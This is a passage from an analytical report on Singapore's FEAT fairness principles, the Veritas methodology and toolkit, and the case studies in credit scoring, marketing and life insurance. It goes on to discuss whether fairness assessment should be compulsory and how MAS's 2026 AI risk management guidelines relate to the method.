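The case by UOB and Element AI is closer to the usual research on fairness than the marketing case is. Treasury Today describes its aim as a set of quantifiable metrics for credit scoring in unsecured lending. The people being scored have already asked for a loan, so the system's owner does not need to estimate who would have borrowed without a call. The PyPI page for *veritastool*, the consortium's later software, includes a credit-scoring example that compares applicants by sex and marital status. Its main fairness measure is "equal opportunity", which compares the share of creditworthy applicants that the model approves in each group. The bank from the earlier sections would pass this test, because it approves 90% of creditworthy applicants among both men and women. A marketing team cannot calculate the equivalent directly, because it does not know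 which customers are persuadable. Gradient Institute's *Banking Finance + Oath (BFO) AI-driven marketing in financial services* says that awareness of AI ethics has grown in credit scoring, while AI-driven marketing has had little attention.

### What a simulated case can show

The published cases use only synthetic or open data because the banks' data is confidential. McCalman adds that competitors could use the details of a real system and that privacy law may cover some of the information. Banks in the team assessed similar systems internally so that the published cases would still be informative about real systems.

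Those internal assessments could test things that a simulation leaves out, such as whether a bank's records of nationality are reliable and whether its staff can get the data they need from other departments. But outsiders cannot tell what the banks learned. HSBC (2021) announced that it had successfully concluded the marketing case but gave no results.

The simulated case shows that a team can get from a broad principle to specific measures, and then to a decision about a personal attribute. Unlike a bank working with actual customers, the designers of a simulation can generate two outcomes for every customer, one with a call and one without, so they can know the true uplift from calling. They can also plant a disadvantage in the data and check whether their measures detect it.

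The finding on foreign nationals is harder to generalise. If a designer gives foreign nationals lower approval rates in simulated data, a model that ignores nationality will tend to overestimate their chances. The result illustrates one way ignoring an attribute can do harm, but not how often this happens in Singapore's banks or how large the effect is. Jamieson and Lai wrote in March 2021 that it was not yet clear how the fairness principles would fare beyond simulated studies. That fairly described the public evidence, though the banks had by then tried the method on live systems.

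A simulation also leaves out the commercial pressure on the people who run a real system. In the invented example, calling at-risk customers earned the bank $1,000 per 1,000 calls after costs. A manager at a real bank who stopped such calls would have to explain the lost profit.

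## What became of the method after 2021

Other organisations took the method over within about a year. On 4 February 2022 MAS released five more white papers from the consortium, which by then had 27 members. They contained a revised fairness methodology, new methodologies for the other FEAT principles, a checklist for institutions to follow while developing a system, and more case studies. The copy of the release on Mondo Visione credits four core teams:

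- The reinsurer Swiss Re and the consulting firm Accenture revised the fairness methodology and applied it to life insurance.
- UOB, the insurer AXA and Accenture wrote the methodology for ethics and accountability.
- Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software firm Truera wrote the one for transparency.
- Accenture and Bank of China built a software toolkit, with support from BNY Mellon, HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB.

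Gradient Institute, Element AI, EY and Firemark Labs were not in any of these teams. HSBC and UOB were the only members of the original core team that still had a leading role. Gradient Institute dates its work to 2020 and says the consortium left ethics, accountability and transparency to a later phase. The institute may have stayed on as an ordinary member, but the release does not credit it with any of the 2022 work.

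### The revised fairness methodology

Swiss Re's company blog post *A journey into Responsible AI* describes the revision. An institution still sets its own fairness objective, picks a measure to match it and examines the personal attributes involved. The main change is that the revision spreads "fairness checkpoints" over four stages of a system's development, whereas the 2021 methodology grouped its 18 questions by topic. The stages are design, preparation of the input data, building and validation, and deployment and monitoring.

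Checkpoints during development should catch some problems earlier. If a bank's records contain too few foreign nationals, a checkpoint at the data stage can reveal this before anyone trains a model on them. An owner who answers the questions only after the model is finished may have to start again to fix the same problem. Different teams may pass different checkpoints without anyone looking at the system as a whole, so an assessor should still read the answers together.

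Both versions scale the effort to the risk, but Swiss Re also wants institutions to consider what an assessment costs, because customers end up paying for it. That is reasonable for a minor system, but it gives the owner of a riskier one an excuse to do less, because the cost of an assessment is easier to estimate than the harm it might prevent. An owner who cites cost should at least have to give a figure and compare it with the number of people the system affects.

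### The life-insurance case

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover someone and on what terms. The case is about a hypothetical insurer in Singapore that wants to sell life insurance to existing customers and uses a model to choose who can go through simplified underwriting. As in 2021, the team used synthetic data.

Under the insurer's objective, the share of qualifying customers who get no offer of simplified underwriting must not differ by more than 20% between groups. This share is the model's false negative rate, and the fairness measure is the ratio of the groups' rates. Swiss Re reports that ethnic groups showed no major differences, but that the result for gender fell outside the limit and suggested a disadvantage for men.

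To illustrate the test, suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women qualify, and the model misses 150 of the men and 100 of the women. The false negative rates are 15% and 10%. Dividing the smaller by the larger gives 0.67, which is below the required 0.8.

The insurer in the case responded by setting a separate threshold for each gender. In the invented example, it might make offers to women who score above 70 and to men who score above 66. If it then missed only 120 men, the ratio would rise to 0.83 and the model would pass. The lower threshold would probably also let in more men who do not qualify, so the insurer has to weigh fairness against accuracy.

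Swiss Re bases the 20% limit on the four-fifths rule, but that rule compares how often each group is successful, while Swiss Re compared how often each group is missed. The invented model originally makes offers to 85% of the qualifying men and 90% of the qualifying women, a ratio of 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. Swiss Re therefore chose the stricter test, and another owner could cite the same rule to justify a much easier one.

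The remedy is also open to challenge, because a man who scores 68 now gets an offer and a woman with the same score does not. Yap and Lim explain that the UK's Equality Act defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex. A company would need legal advice before copying the remedy in Britain. Swiss Re lists how to assess fairness across borders among the questions that industry and regulators still have to clarify. Another is how to reconcile fairness tests, which need data on gender and ethnicity, with the principle that firms should collect as little personal data as possible.

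### How the toolkit turns judgements into settings

Version 1.0 of the Veritas Toolkit came out with the 2022 papers. It is open-source software that computes and displays fairness measures, with worked examples for credit scoring and marketing loans. The credit-scoring example on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, shows how much an owner has to decide before the software can compute anything.

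| Setting | Value in the example | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `p_var` | SEX, MARRIAGE | Which personal attributes to test |
| `p_grp` | 1 for each attribute | Which group to compare the others with |
| `fair_concern` | eligible | Whom the concern is for, here the applicants who deserve a loan |
| `fair_priority` | benefit | Whether to focus on benefits or harms |
| `fair_impact` | significant | How much the decision affects people |
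| `fair_metric_name` | equal_opportunity | Which fairness measure matters most |
| `fair_threshold` | 0.43 | What result is acceptable |

The owner can then run four functions. `evaluate` computes the performance and fairness measures, and `tradeoff` compares the two. `feature_importance` shows what changes when each protected attribute is left out in turn, the test described under Part D. `compile` saves everything to a file. The toolkit does much of the arithmetic for Parts C and D, but people still have to identify the harms, investigate the data and plan the monitoring.

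An assessor can read the settings in a minute and ask the owner to defend each one. But an owner could type "significant" without thinking, or copy the example unchanged. The page gives no reason for the threshold of 0.43. If it is the largest acceptable gap in approval rates, a bank could approve 90% of creditworthy men and 50% of creditworthy women and still pass.

The example also merges two of the four codes for marital status into a third, leaving two groups. That simplifies the comparison, but nobody could then tell whether people in the merged categories were worse off. If an owner doesn't specify the main fairness measure, the toolkit supplies one automatically, although the Veritas team had wanted owners to choose and justify it themselves. The toolkit accepts custom measures, so a bank could add one that gives more weight to severe harms.

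The consortium, which had grown to 31 members, released version 2.0 of the Veritas Toolkit on 26 June 2023. According to a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023), the new version improved the fairness assessment and added ethics, accountability and transparency. MAS had also worked with some AI vendors to integrate the toolkit into their products.

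In February 2022 MAS said it was working with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Personal Data Protection Commission to include the toolkit in the commission's general framework for testing trustworthy AI. The law firm's summary of version 2.0 does not mention this plan, and there is no clear evidence of what came of it.

### How far institutions have used the method

The evidence gets thinner as the kind of use becomes more demanding.

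| Kind of uptake | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Publication by a regulator | MAS released the fairness methodology in 2021 and the revision in 2022 |
| Software | Two versions of the toolkit, and integration with some vendors' products |
| Pilots | Live assessments at two banks by early 2021, and seven institutions in a later pilot |
| Routine use | Indirect evidence only, with no count of systems assessed |
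| Public disclosure | No completed assessment of a live system found |

The seven institutions tested how well the Veritas methodology fitted their internal governance. Rahmat Lim & Partners report that the lessons were to use a consistent framework across countries, match the amount of governance to the risk, and train staff. These lessons are useful for running a programme, but they do not show whether any customers got fairer decisions.

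Swiss Re wrote in 2022 that it was integrating the FEAT methodology into its data governance. It had also helped insurers in South East Asia launch similar underwriting systems. Four models were in use, but Swiss Re did not say whether anyone had assessed them with the new method. This is evidence that the company committed to the methodology, but not that it carried out regular assessments.

DataGuidance's *Singapore*, a regulatory news item, describes a paper of 30 June 2022 in which MAS reviewed whether certain institutions' policies met the FEAT fairness objectives and how well they worked in actual uses of AI. IAPP's *Singapore financial regulator reviews AI fairness principles* adds that MAS made recommendations for implementing them. The review is good evidence that MAS took fairness seriously after publishing the Principles, but weaker evidence that institutions used the Veritas method,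 because a bank can follow F1 to F4 using its own procedure.

A later MAS paper on how banks manage the risks of AI models also leaves unclear whether Veritas influenced their practices. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* lists fairness among the areas of good practice, along with independent validation or peer review before deployment. Banks already had independent model reviews before Veritas, so those practices could have developed without it. An institution could show that the method had become routine by publishing how many systems it had assessed and how many it had changed as a result.

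### Should assessment be compulsory?

Institutions don't have to use the method, and those with the least fair systems have the most reason to avoid it. This is a serious objection to relying on voluntary guidance, but there are reasonable arguments for starting with it.

Yap and Lim, who want a reporting requirement, note that regulators hesitate to impose strict rules because AI changes quickly and even specialists are unsure how to put ethical ideals into practice. Critics also say such rules stifle innovation. A law in 2021 could have made one measure compulsory for every bank, including for systems it did not suit. France's financial regulator was still cautious five years later, arguing in a discussion paper on fairness that firms' choices of measures, thresholds and bias-correction methods cannot be entirely standardised and must fit the context, data and objectives (ACPR, 2026).

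These are good reasons not to impose a single measure, but much weaker reasons for making the whole assessment optional. A regulator could require each institution to set an objective, choose a measure and record its reasons, while leaving the choices to the institution. ACPR's paper similarly recommends that firms make explicit objectives, documented choices and suitable controls part of how they already manage model risk.

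The comply-or-explain rule that Yap and Lim propose would go further, because firms would report publicly. They compare it to sustainability reporting, in which companies describe how and why they selected the issues they cover. They point out that Microsoft's 2021 annual report is over 100 pages long but has fewer than ten sentences on the risks of AI.

Part of their case is that investors in sustainable funds will care about fair AI, and they cite growth in these funds from $453 billion in 2013 to $760 billion in 2018. Some investors may care, but this seems a weak protection for a bank's customers. In the invented marketing example, calls to at-risk customers were profitable, so a shareholder who read an honest report might ask for more calls. Regulators and consumer groups would probably make better use of the information.

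Their argument about legal risk is more persuasive, and it suggests one reason voluntary assessment may fail. They explain that a person who claims indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act has to show a disadvantage but not its cause, and can use statistics as evidence. The firm then has to justify the practice. A bank that measures a gap between groups may therefore produce evidence against itself, which a bank can avoid by never measuring. Requiring every bank to assess its systems would remove this advantage.

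### The 2026 Guidelines

On 7 October 2026, MAS set firmer expectations by issuing Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS considers how well an institution follows them when it judges how risky that institution is.

The Guidelines take effect on 7 October 2027. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from that date and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the first deadline covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle and the capabilities that institutions need.

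The later deadline probably applies to fairness. The draft that MAS released for consultation in November 2025, announced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), placed fairness among the life-cycle controls. If the final version does the same, institutions will have until almost ten years after the FEAT Principles to meet its expectations on fairness.

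The draft also resembles the Veritas method in that institutions should define what counts as a "fair" outcome and have controls to achieve it. *Singapore*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the Guidelines as a complement to FEAT. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* covers the draft's provisions on fairness testing, analysis of subpopulations and independent validation of high-risk AI. A bank that had completed the 2021 assessment would already have a written objective, results for each group and an assessor's judgement, but it could still choose a definition of fairness that is easy to meet.

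MAS said that respondents to the consultation expressed "strong support" for a principles-based approach proportionate to risk. The financial industry body ASIFMA (2026) backed MAS's objective but objected that the draft covered too much and put too heavy a burden on low-impact tools. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters considered the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work.

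Xinhua's report on the final version, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), lists four key expectations: clear accountability for oversight, management of risks across the life cycle, control of risks from third-party AI, and proportionate application. It does not mention fairness, FEAT or Veritas. The Guidelines may still cover them, since the report is short, so a bank planning its work should check the wording of Sections 5 and 6. The four expectations also do not include a duty to publish assessments, which was the main thing Yap and Lim wanted.

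Practical help with the Guidelines now comes from a newer project, an AI risk management toolkit that MAS published on 20 March 2026. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms developed it. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a detailed handbook on traditional AI, generative AI and AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. An Executive Handbook also supports the Guidelines, and Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* presents FEAT and Veritas as its background.

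Newer AI systems also fit the original toolkit less well. The credit-scoring example requires a list of the model's predictions and a list of outcomes, and a lender has at least some of both. A chatbot that advises customers about debt produces neither, unless staff grade its answers. A bank could still use Part A to work out whom bad advice would harm, and compare the graded answers given to fluent and less fluent English speakers. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for AI agents.
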